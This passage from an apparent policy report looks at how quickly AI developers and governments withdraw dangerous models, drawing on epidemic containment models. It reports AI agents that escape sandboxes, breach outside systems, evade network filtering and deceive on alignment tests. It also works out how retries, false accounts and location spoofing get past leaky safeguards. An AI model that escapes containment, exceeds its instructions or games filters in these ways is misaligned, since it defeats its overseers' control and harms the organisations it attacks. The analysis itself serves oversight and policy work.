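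The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared them to resume one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

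OpenAI had meanwhile slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not "rule out" critical cyberattack capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August. The delay caused little disruption because no customer had the model yet. GPT-6 Astra went on sale the following month.

Anthropic didn't follow with its own pause. It said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions Anthropic's later admission that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, which makes that claim look weaker.

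The August pause came with a rule for stopping runs. OpenAI aims for its monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

A month later, on 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the August rule applied to this alert, the stop came about two hours late.

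OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The public learned of the suspension only on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed other incidents from the summer, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October.

OpenAI has since built a faster switch. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also if the system itself goes down. With such a switch, the September run could have ended within 20 minutes of the breach if the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a stop. The system covers research work, not customer products, and it doesn't shorten the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do.

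OpenAI cancelled another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after testing it but before any customer could use it. The company had planned an October release but confirmed on 28 September that it would not go ahead, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Those two faults would matter more in a model that is better at working without human help, and people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at this than GPT-6 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

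| Case | Warning | Decision | Effect | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers before release; users from 25 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April | None |
| Fable 5 | Amazon's report, by 12 June 2026 | 12 June | 12 June | 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Amazon's report on Fable 5 | 12 June | 12 June | Partial from 26 June |
| First training pause | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | By early August | By early August | After two weeks, except the largest run |
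| Second training pause | Alert on 20 September 2026 | 20 September | Run stopped about 2.5 hours after the alert | 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed alignment tests | By 28 September 2026 | Before release | None |

These timelines come mainly from two companies' own accounts and cover only faults that somebody caught, so the table would omit a model that did harm for months undetected.

### Three shapes of harm

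Whether four days or 18 days is a long time depends on how the harm builds up. Suppose a model causes 10 units of harm a day, where a unit could be one successful fraud or one break-in. If the daily rate stays the same, a week's wait costs 70 units. If it grows at rate r, the harm over d days is:

harm from waiting = 10 × (e^(rd) − 1) / r

With a doubling time of three days, r is 0.231, and the week costs about 175 units.

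| Days of waiting | Flat harm | Harm doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 30 | 43 |
| 7 | 70 | 175 |
| 15 | 150 | 1,342 |
| 18 | 180 | 2,727 |

A check that takes a day or two allows about the same total harm whether the daily rate is steady or growing, but a long investigation allows far more if the rate is growing. Growth is also hard to recognise in time. After three days the totals in the table are 30 and 43, and if the units are incidents that arrive at random, that difference could easily be chance.

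The daily harm from GPT-4o's sycophancy was probably close to constant. One user's flattering conversation didn't make another user's worse, so harm rose only with the amount of use, and five days did roughly five times as much harm as one. If people pass a jailbreak to each other, the daily harm could grow for a while. That growth would slow as the people who want to misuse the model learn of the jailbreak, just as an epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect.

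The figures for growing harm hold only if withdrawal ends the harm immediately. If people keep using attack tools they have already made with the model, the harm declines gradually instead, as infections do after a lockdown. Suppose it declines at a rate of 0.1 a day. Withdrawing the model immediately then leaves 100 units of harm still to come, and withdrawing it a week later leaves about 500, because the daily harm has risen fivefold in the meantime. Including this later harm, the week's delay adds about 580 units instead of 175. If the harm is flat before withdrawal, the same amount follows whenever the model is withdrawn, so a week's delay still adds 70 units.

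When weights are stolen or published, the harm from waiting takes a third shape, a single step. Waiting does no harm until the weights get out, but then other people have a working copy that withdrawing the hosted model can't take back. Suppose a theft would eventually cause 10,000 units of harm and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening on any given day. The expected harm from waiting a week is then 10,000 × (1 − 0.999⁷), or about 70 units, the same as for flat harm. But 993 weeks in 1,000 would pass without a theft, so a developer who judged the risk by experience would conclude that waiting was harmless.

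After a developer cuts off customers, the model's weights are still on its servers, where an intruder can reach them. To reduce the chance of theft, the developer has to secure or disconnect those servers before an intruder gets in.

### Acting before the facts are in

Officials and developers usually have to decide before they know whether the danger exists. Suppose checking takes d days. A developer can withdraw the model now and check while it is off, or leave it running and withdraw it only if the check confirms the danger.

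If the danger is real, the model ends up withdrawn either way, and leaving it running adds d days of harm, H. If the danger is not real, the model ends up in service either way. Withdrawing it immediately costs the users d days of service, C, whether or not the danger is real. With p as the probability that the danger is real, immediate withdrawal is the better choice when:

p × H > C

Suppose users lose 50 units of benefit if the model is withdrawn for a week. With flat harm, immediate withdrawal makes sense only if the danger is more than 71 per cent likely to be real (50/70). With harm that doubles every three days, 29 per cent is enough (50/175). If the check takes only one day, users lose about 7 units and the growing harm is about 11, so the threshold rises to about 64 per cent. A developer facing a growing danger should therefore often allow a day for checking but not a week. If the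 daily check stays inconclusive, the probability needed to justify withdrawal falls each day, reaching 16 per cent by the seventh.

H includes only harm that the withdrawal would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from another model the same day, H is close to zero, and even certainty about the jailbreak wouldn't justify withdrawing the first model. This was the case for the technique in Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's evidence, because other public models could give the same help.

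The government may have feared something worse on 12 June. Amazon's technique could have been a first sign that Fable 5's safeguards would fail more generally and release the full abilities of Mythos 5, in which case H would have been very large. But a comparison with older models could have quickly shown how much the reported technique added, and Anthropic had already made one, with GPT-5.5, when it published its objection that day. Officials had good reason not to rely on the developer's word, but they could have asked CAISI to repeat the comparison. Waiting a day or two for the result would have done little harm under any of the three shapes, unless a theft or a disastrous attack happened in that time. On this reasoning the order was premature, though the government may have had evidence that it didn't share.

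Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to score jailbreaks on four criteria, which cover much of what the calculation needs:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

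The capability and breadth scores help to estimate the size of H, and the effort and discoverability scores help to estimate how fast it would grow. The scores aren't probabilities, though, and the proposal doesn't include what would be lost by withdrawing a model.

Under the proposal, Anthropic would begin emergency measures against the worst jailbreaks once it had confirmed how severe they were. OpenAI's August rule instead requires staff to pause a training run unless they can show that the alarm is false. Both approaches can be sensible. Pausing a run for an hour inconveniences a research team, so C is small and even an unlikely danger justifies the pause. Withdrawing a public model disrupts millions of people, which justifies asking for more evidence first, as long as gathering it doesn't take weeks.

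### False alarms and the people who depend on a model

Withdrawing a model can be the right decision even if it turns out to have been unnecessary. At the 29 per cent threshold, about seven in ten borderline withdrawals would be false alarms. These false alarms still do harm, usually to people who had no part in the decision.

For individual users of Fable 5, the time to substitute (the time needed to obtain another model good enough for the same purpose) may have been close to zero, because they could switch to Opus 4.8. Businesses had more to do. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool, automated agent and customer system that might call the banned models, including systems set to adopt the newest model automatically. Before moving that work to another model, companies also had to consider whether customer contracts, data rules or industry regulations required a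 fresh review. The order also covered indirect use by foreign staff, so a company could break the law through a connection it had forgotten.

The Mythos 5 cut-off also did a different kind of harm, because it took a tool away from defenders who were using it to find and repair security flaws. The government restored their access first, but only after two weeks and only for some US organisations. For a model that can be used for both attack and defence, C must include the attacks that defenders would have prevented with it.

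Users also come to depend on a model more over time. Few companies could have built much around Fable 5 by its fourth day, but many more would have a month later. The protests when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 showed how attached people can become to a model after a year. This is a separate reason to act early, even if harm isn't growing, because each week on the market makes a withdrawal more disruptive. Canceling a model before release disrupts users very little, which is why OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra over test results alone.

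Developers and governments are both likely to weigh these costs badly. A developer loses revenue if it withdraws a model, while other people suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. A security agency would be blamed for an attack but would lose little from an outage. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) praised OpenAI's decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be making it. Several researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* agreed in part. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight of such decisions and a way to learn how companies make them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought OpenAI was clearly right to withhold it, but added that the published information didn't show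 how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that information, an outsider can't estimate p or check the company's judgement.

### Legal deadlines and powers

Three laws now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but only one includes a power to take a model off the market.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let any official order a developer to withdraw a model.

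New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter limit of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped that ban when they brought the law closer to California's.

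The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most capable ones) to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine those that refuse. The Commission may first open a dialogue with the developer, so this power is likely to work more slowly than the US order did.

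| Law | Time allowed for a first report | Power to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | None |
| AI Act (EU), with code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes |

If harm stays at 10 units a day, it totals 30 units after 72 hours and 150 after 15 days. If it starts at that rate and doubles every three days, it totals 43 units after 72 hours and about 1,340 after 15 days. A 15-day reporting deadline allows five doublings before the state is notified, so it is reasonable for learning from accidents but poorly suited to stopping a growing danger.

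The definitions of a reportable incident leave a larger gap than the reporting deadlines. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. But theft is the clearest case of an irreversible harm, and the copies may have spread widely by the time someone is hurt. The European code is better here because it makes the theft itself reportable within five days. Neither GPT-4o's sycophancy nor the Fable 5 jailbreak seems to meet SB 53's definition, because neither involved the deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks that the definition mostly requires.

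The Californian and European rules partly cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with those rules, extends to some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. This matters because most of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 happened before release. In one, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot. Every legal deadline begins when the developer discovers or confirms an incident, so none limits how long an incident can go unnoticed.

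The federal government's order against Fable 5 did not rely on any of these laws. It used export controls, which let it act within hours but without the published criteria, evidence or route of appeal that Anthropic said it wanted. The government also acted without rules comparable to those the two US states have written, which include no power to withdraw models.

### How late incident reports arrive

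To use the decision rule, a regulator has to know whether harm is growing, and news reports are a poor guide. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies disease surveillance methods to the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from the media that held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The paper aims to sort each kind of harm into a phase, such as rare, rapidly expanding or endemic (persistent at a steady level). It corrects the counts for late reports, the amount of use and bursts of media attention.

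The researchers tested the method on self-driving cars. California requires companies that test such cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days and the cars' total mileage every year. The incident database held 75 cases from 2014 to 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. Its monthly counts correlated only weakly with the official ones (0.12), and shifting the series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did little to improve the match. When the researchers used each source to assign a phase to each month, the phases matched 15 per cent of the time, against about 10 per cent by chance.

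The number of incidents stayed flat while the cars drove far more miles, so the rate per mile may have been falling, although the decline was too uncertain to rule out chance. Reports of harm from a chatbot might similarly double in a month only because the number of users had doubled, and a regulator who thought a jailbreak was spreading would overestimate the harm from waiting. AI companies know how much people use their models, but SB 53 doesn't require them to publish it the way California's carmakers publish miles driven.

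Reports of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) arrive much faster. Since 2021 the median delay has been one day, though a median isn't comparable with the 170-day average for cars, because a few very late reports can greatly raise an average. Still, prompt reporting hasn't brought the problem under control. Abraham and colleagues estimated that the underlying risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and remained high for all 43 months that followed. They could identify that date only in retrospect, and they measured the use of deepfake tools by the stars programmers gave them on the code-sharing site GitHub, which only roughly reflect real use.

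They attribute the difference between the two technologies to who can switch them off. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all its autonomous driving, and reported incidents returned to their usual level within a year. Deepfake software had by then begun to spread among anonymous users, and no agency can recall it. They found that risk fell significantly after a TikTok policy of August 2020, but did not fall, or rose, after the EU AI Act and the international declarations of 2022 to 2024. The TikTok estimate is uncertain because deepfake incidents were still rare in 2020, so a handful of cases could change it. But the pattern fits the cases at Anthropic and OpenAI, which could stop a model within a day because they ran every copy themselves.

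## Partial and leaky containment

A company that runs every copy of a model can stop it completely, but that also cuts off harmless users. Companies and governments therefore often block only some countries, customers or topics, and accept that some misuse will get through. Governments make a similar compromise at their borders during an epidemic abroad. They cancel flights, test passengers and quarantine arrivals, but a few infected travellers still get in. In most studies, even strict border measures delay an epidemic by days or weeks but don't prevent it.

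### Why blocking most imported cases buys little time

Suppose an epidemic abroad grows at rate r, and the number of infected people arriving in a country grows with it. If border controls let a fraction f of them through, arrivals start from a lower level but keep growing at the same rate. They reach any given level later than they would have without controls, by:

delay = ln(1/f) / r

Blocking some infected travellers delays an epidemic by the time it needs to make up for the cases stopped at the border. Blocking half of them delays it by one doubling time, blocking 90 per cent by 3.3, and blocking 99 per cent by 6.6. If cases double every three days, as they did in Europe in early 2020, those delays are 3, 10 and 20 days.

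*Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* (Mateus, Otete and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 23 studies, most of them simulations. In one, by Scalia Tomba and Wallinga (2008), blocking 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent of imported cases delayed the epidemic by an average of 11.5, 23 and 35 days. The rule gives the same delays if r is 0.2, a doubling time of about 3.5 days. The two ought to agree because both assume simple exponential growth, so more detailed simulations are a better test. The review also lists a study by Ferguson and colleagues (2006), which simulated individual people and got results close to the rule's, and one by Hollingsworth and colleagues (2006), which appears to contradict it.

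| Imported cases blocked | Delay rule, r = 0.2 | Scalia Tomba and Wallinga | Ferguson and colleagues, Great Britain, R = 2 | Hollingsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 days | – | – | 6.6 days |
| 90% | 11.5 days | 11.5 days | 10 days | 13 days |
| 99% | 23 days | 23 days | 26 days | 133 days |
| 99.9% | 34.5 days | 35 days | 40 days | – |

The figures from Hollingsworth and colleagues instead measure the average gap between exported cases. When the source country has a fixed number of cases, about 100 a day in this model, cutting travel to a fifth, a tenth or a hundredth makes that gap 5, 10 or 100 times as long, and the figures stand in the same ratio. Without restrictions, the gap would be 1.3 days. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* (Ryu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gives the same results as 5.3, 11.7 and 131.7 days, which are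 the same gaps minus those 1.3 days.

Cutting a steady flow of cases by 99 per cent makes the wait for the next one 100 times as long. But if cases in the source country keep doubling every 3.5 days, the average wait for a case to get past the same restriction is only about 14 days. By the time the source had 100 cases a day, about four infected travellers would have left. The figure of 133 days is therefore realistic only if the source country stops its outbreak from growing.

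During the 2009 influenza pandemic, traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40 per cent after the international alert. In *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011) fitted a model of 220 countries to the dates the virus reached each one. They estimated that the fall in travel delayed those arrivals by less than three days on average, and that a 90 per cent fall would have delayed them by about two weeks. Leaving seasonal effects aside, their assumptions imply an r of about 0.18, for which the rule gives delays of 2.8 and 12.6 days. In the model, starting the restrictions up to six weeks before the alert still delayed arrivals by less than 20 days.

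Some observations suggest that border measures work better than this. Ryu and colleagues cite an estimate that screening arriving passengers in 2009 delayed the virus by an average of 7 to 12 days. But screening at airports in New Zealand and Japan caught only about 6 per cent of infected travellers, which under the rule should delay the virus by less than half a day. The 7-to-12-day estimate has an uncertainty range of 0 to 30 days, and countries that screened passengers may also have taken other precautions that contributed to the delay.

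Epstein, Goedecke and colleagues (2007) argued in *Controlling Pandemic Flu* that even a short delay can be worthwhile if a government uses it to prepare hospitals or distribute vaccine. In their simulations, cutting air travel by 95 per cent delayed the first infected arrival in the United States from day 18 to day 31 when the outbreak began in Hong Kong. It did not delay the first arrival when the outbreak began in London in January, probably because the virus crossed the Atlantic in under six days, before London had the 1,000 cases that triggered the restrictions. When the outbreak began in Hong Kong in January, the restrictions raised the final number of cases in the world's large cities by 9 per cent, because the delay pushed local epidemics into the influenza season.

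### Closing Wuhan after the virus had left

On 23 January 2020, China closed off Wuhan, where Covid-19 was first identified. *The effect of travel restrictions on the geographical spread of COVID-19* (Quilty, Diamond and colleagues, 2020) estimated from phone location data that daily departures fell by 92.7 per cent, from 345,000 to 25,300. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 days. With those two numbers, the rule gives a delay of 16 days, but Chinazzi and colleagues found that the closure delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days.

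The rule assumes that the epidemic at the destination depends on new arrivals, and by late January it no longer did. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that about 7,500 people in mainland China outside Wuhan had caught the virus by the day before the closure. According to Quilty and colleagues, the virus had probably been spreading locally in Beijing, Chongqing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen since the first days of January. About 465 infected travellers had reached Beijing by 23 January and had led to about 4,000 local cases. In the simulations, stopping further arrivals made no substantial difference in any of the four cities, though it may have helped some smaller ones.

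The closure helped other countries more, at least at first. Wuhan had been the source of about 86 per cent of cases exported from China, and in the model, exports fell by 77 per cent. Within two or three weeks they were rising again, this time from Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen.

*Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) estimated that China would have had 118 per cent more cases in the following week if Wuhan had stayed open. This is in line with the estimate by Chinazzi and colleagues, although it sounds much more favourable. An increase of 118 per cent is only slightly more than one doubling, which corresponds to a delay of 4.7 days if cases double every 4.2 days.

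The evidence from Hong Kong, which tightened its border with the mainland in February 2020, is more contradictory. *Modelling the impact of travel restrictions on COVID-19 cases in Hong Kong* estimates that complete closure could cut total cases by 14 per cent. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Hong Kong's border restriction policy* finds that infections grew faster than in a comparison based on mainland cities with looser travel rules. The border restrictions are very unlikely to have sped up the virus, and the mainland cities probably had stricter internal measures that would have slowed their outbreaks regardless of travel. Neither result suggests that the restrictions had a large effect once the virus was spreading locally.

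### How much transmission has to be blocked

Let m be the number of infected people who arrive during one generation of infection, the time it takes one case to produce the next. Then:

new infections = R × infections in the previous generation + m

A border measure reduces m but leaves R unchanged, and R determines whether the outbreak grows. *Why do border controls fail to stabilise epidemics?* (2025) derives this from control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems stable. A system's stability depends on its feedback loop, which in an epidemic is infections causing further infections. Border measures change only what enters that loop, so they can't make a growing outbreak shrink. If the regions on both sides of the border coordinate their measures, the restrictions become part of the loop and can stabilise the spread.

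Suppose ten infected people arrive in a country each generation and R inside the country is 0.8. New infections settle at 50 per generation, and blocking 90 per cent of arrivals reduces that to five. If R is 1.5, infections eventually grow by half each generation whether or not arrivals are blocked, and blocking 90 per cent of them delays the epidemic by less than six generations.

To stop growth, measures inside the country have to block more than this share of transmission:

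1 − 1/R

The share of transmission that must be blocked to stop an epidemic growing is 33 per cent for an R of 1.5, 64 per cent for the 2.8 that Knock and colleagues estimated for England, and 75 per cent for an R of 4. Blocking these shares can work where a 99 per cent border ban fails, because measures inside the country act on every generation of infections. The ban divides the number of infections by 100 once. Halving transmission divides it by two in each generation, so after ten generations there are 1,024 times fewer infections than there would have been otherwise. Quilty and colleagues assumed an R of 2.2, for which the threshold is 55 per cent. In their simulations, blocking 50 per cent of transmission roughly levelled off the Chinese outbreaks, and blocking 75 per cent made them shrink, whether or not Wuhan was closed.

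Leaks matter most when R is close to 1. At an R of 0.95, each imported case leads to 20 infections on average, including itself, before the chain dies out. A study reported by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine found that travel restrictions can be effective in countries where R is between 0.95 and 1.05, but not where the virus is already spreading rapidly.

Arino, Djuikem and Hurford (2026), in *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures*, simulated an epidemic that spreads from one community to another. With a reproduction number of 1.5 in both communities, the epidemic infected an average of 49 per cent of the second. A complete travel ban imposed when the second community detected its first case, on day 73 on average, cut infections there by 73 per cent. Waiting for 11 local cases cut them by less than 20 per cent. A ban imposed after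 the first community had detected 60 cases worked better than one imposed at the second community's first case, because infected travellers arrive before anyone detects them. Testing passengers before departure made almost no difference, since people who had only just caught the disease passed the test.

Borders have kept diseases out when there were few ways in and the authorities guarded all of them. Arino and colleagues give the example of Nunavut in northern Canada, which made travellers spend two weeks in quarantine hotels before they flew in. It recorded no Covid-19 case until November 2020. In the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, according to Ryu and colleagues, strict maritime quarantine delayed the disease by 3 to 30 months on four South Pacific islands. Hong Kong has more ways in, and a simulation that Mateus and colleagues describe suggests that closing one route helps less while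 others stay open. Blocking 99 per cent of air travel delayed the epidemic's peak there by up to two weeks. Blocking land travel as well raised the delay to three and a half weeks, and adding sea travel raised it to three months.

A partial filter can also keep a second safeguard from being overwhelmed. Suppose contact tracers can handle 50 imported cases a day and 80 arrive. Thirty go untraced, and any of them can start an outbreak. Halving arrivals to 40 lets the tracers reach everyone. The epidemiologist David Fisman similarly criticizes models that look only at how a disease enters a country for ignoring differences in how well countries control it afterwards.

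When misuse of an AI model doesn't spread from one user to another, R is zero and only m is left in the equation. Blocking 99 per cent of equally harmful misuse then removes 99 per cent of the harm, so a leaky restriction can be far more useful than a leaky border. It is much less useful if a single success can do most of the damage, as when a thief copies a model's weights.

### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

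Two measures can block the same share of transmission and still lead to very different outcomes. If a disease has an R of 4, a leaky measure that halves everyone's risk at each exposure reduces R to 2. So does an all-or-nothing measure that protects half the population completely and leaves the other half unprotected. The outbreak therefore initially grows at the same speed under either measure.

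The standard equation for the final size of an epidemic is then z = 1 − e^(−2z), which gives a z of about 0.8. Under the leaky measure, z is the share of the whole population that eventually catches the disease, or about 80 per cent. Under the all-or-nothing measure, z is the share of the unprotected half, so only about 40 per cent of the population catches it. The leaky measure leads to more infections because people with partial protection keep meeting infected people, and most of them eventually catch the disease.

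Safeguards on AI models are often leaky, and a user who wants to get past one can choose how many times to try. If a filter stops a fraction b of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − bⁿ

For a filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Attempts | Leaky filter, stops 99% | Leaky filter, stops 99.9% | All-or-nothing filter, fails for 1% of users |
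|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |

Developers have to test retries to distinguish the first filter from the third, since both stop 99 per cent of first attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the filter always judges identical text the same way, resending a refused request fails again, so retrying succeeds less often than the formula predicts. If the user learns from each refusal, the chance of success rises with every attempt, and retrying succeeds more often than predicted.

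Filters can also fail together. If two filters each miss 1 per cent of attempts and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss 1 in 10,000, which cuts an attacker's chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts to about 1 per cent. But if the same wording defeats both, the second filter adds nothing. A developer who multiplies the two failure rates without testing the filters together may think the model is 100 times safer than it is.

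The provider can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after five blocked requests, a user facing the 99 per cent filter has about a 5 per cent chance of success per account and will need about 20 accounts on average. The filter is still as leaky, but getting through it takes more effort, and how much more depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

### Restrictions by country and by customer

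A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, so a country block can stop people who do not try to appear elsewhere. Those who do try are likely to include the people the block is meant to stop. Suppose 1,000 people in a blocked country try to use a model, and ten of them intend serious harm. If the block stops 99 per cent of the others but only five of those ten, it stops more than 98 per cent of the people but leaves half of the danger.

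A sponsored post published in 2026 by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, pointed out that nationality is harder to check than location. A foreign national may be working in California and an American may be travelling in France, so the provider has to know who each user is. Anthropic therefore couldn't apply the June 2026 order to foreign nationals alone. Even a check that identified 99 per cent of them would have left the company in breach, because if 100 million users were foreign, a million would still have had access.

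Whether some leaks would have been tolerable depends on which threat the government feared. A check that stopped most foreign users would have prevented much of the harm from ordinary cybercrime, but it would have offered little protection against a foreign intelligence service, which can find someone with the right nationality to act for it. Such a service could also have obtained access through an American account before the order, so the order's focus on nationality fits neither threat well.

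Anthropic may be better able to comply with a narrower order in future. According to the ISACA post, Anthropic changed its privacy terms a few days after the directive so that it could ask users to prove their identity. Identity checks also make it harder for people whose accounts are closed to open new ones, but they require millions of harmless users to hand over personal documents.

With a list of approved customers, nobody has access until the provider grants it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 this way. This is the closest a hosted model comes to Nunavut's few airports, since the provider can watch each entrance. People who aren't on the list can't get in by retrying. Access can still leak through customers, for example through a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and each new customer adds another entrance. The drawback is that most people who could use the model well don't get access.

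### Restrictions by topic

Anthropic says the classifier it added before Fable 5's return blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers only this technique, not jailbreaks in general. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding, someone who made 100 attempts would probably succeed at least once. However, Anthropic says that what gets past this classifier isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

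What a jailbreak unlocks matters more than how often it works. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests within that margin, and those answers are unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them and so largely removes the safeguards for anyone who knows it. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though researchers were still looking.

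A wider margin blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than that of any earlier model, and the new classifier flags even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company didn't publish the rate of false alarms. It sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user, so a programmer with a harmless question still gets an answer.

False alarms can far outnumber real ones even when a classifier is accurate. Suppose one in 10,000 coding requests is malicious, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. In a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 malicious ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of its flags are false alarms.

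This limits how harshly a provider can punish retries. Under the five-strikes rule above, a harmless programmer whose requests are wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the time would lose the account after about 500 requests. The provider can allow more blocked requests before it closes an account, but that also gives an attacker more attempts. It can also have people review suspicious accounts before closing them. Reviewers, like contact tracers, can handle only so many cases, so reducing false alarms may do more for security than blocking a slightly larger share of attacks.

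Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks gives a high score for ease of weaponization to techniques that work on the first or second try, and a low score to those that need skilled prompting and many retries. This is sensible when a person has to make each attempt, but a program can repeat requests without human effort. A technique that fails 99 times in 100 therefore deserves a low score only if the provider notices the failures and acts on them.

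### Copying through false accounts and renting restricted chips

Some users collect a model's answers to train another model. This is called distillation, and it gives the new model some of the original's abilities. A developer whom the provider has barred can collect the answers through accounts opened under false names. Each request may look harmless on its own, so a filter that judges requests one at a time is poorly suited to catching distillation. The provider has to look for patterns across many accounts.

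Suppose the developer needs 10 million answers, and the provider detects and closes each account after it has collected 10,000. The developer then needs 1,000 accounts, which takes 10 days at 100 new accounts a day. If the provider instead closes each account after 1,000 answers, the developer needs 10,000 accounts and 100 days. Leaky containment works well here because the developer opens accounts at a constant rate. If that rate instead grows continuously from 100 a day, doubling every week, the same improvement in detection only lengthens the wait from 7 days to 24. The provider therefore has the best chance of causing a long delay if it makes accounts hard to open in bulk.

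A developer that collects only some of the answers can still use them to improve a model. A provider that discovers the false accounts after sending the last answer is like the Chinese authorities who closed Wuhan after the virus had reached Beijing.

Governments restrict exports of advanced AI chips to slow the development of powerful models in rival countries, but developers there can still rent chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet. If a country would have got 60 per cent of its computing power from imported chips and 40 per cent from rented ones, blocking 99 per cent of the imports still leaves it with about 41 per cent of the total, or more if it can rent more. As with Hong Kong's air, land and sea routes, closing one route achieves much less than closing all of them.

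Unlike imported infections, though, imported computing power doesn't multiply on its own. A developer with 41 per cent of the chips it wanted must train a smaller model or take more than twice as long to train the same one, so a partial block has a roughly proportional effect. Extending the rules to remote access can close more of the gap, but the data centre then has to establish who its customer is and who that customer works for. This is harder than tracing a shipped chip by its serial number and shipping address, because the customer may be a shell company. Enforcement therefore depends on the same kind of identity check that Anthropic couldn't carry out in June.

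## Compliance decay

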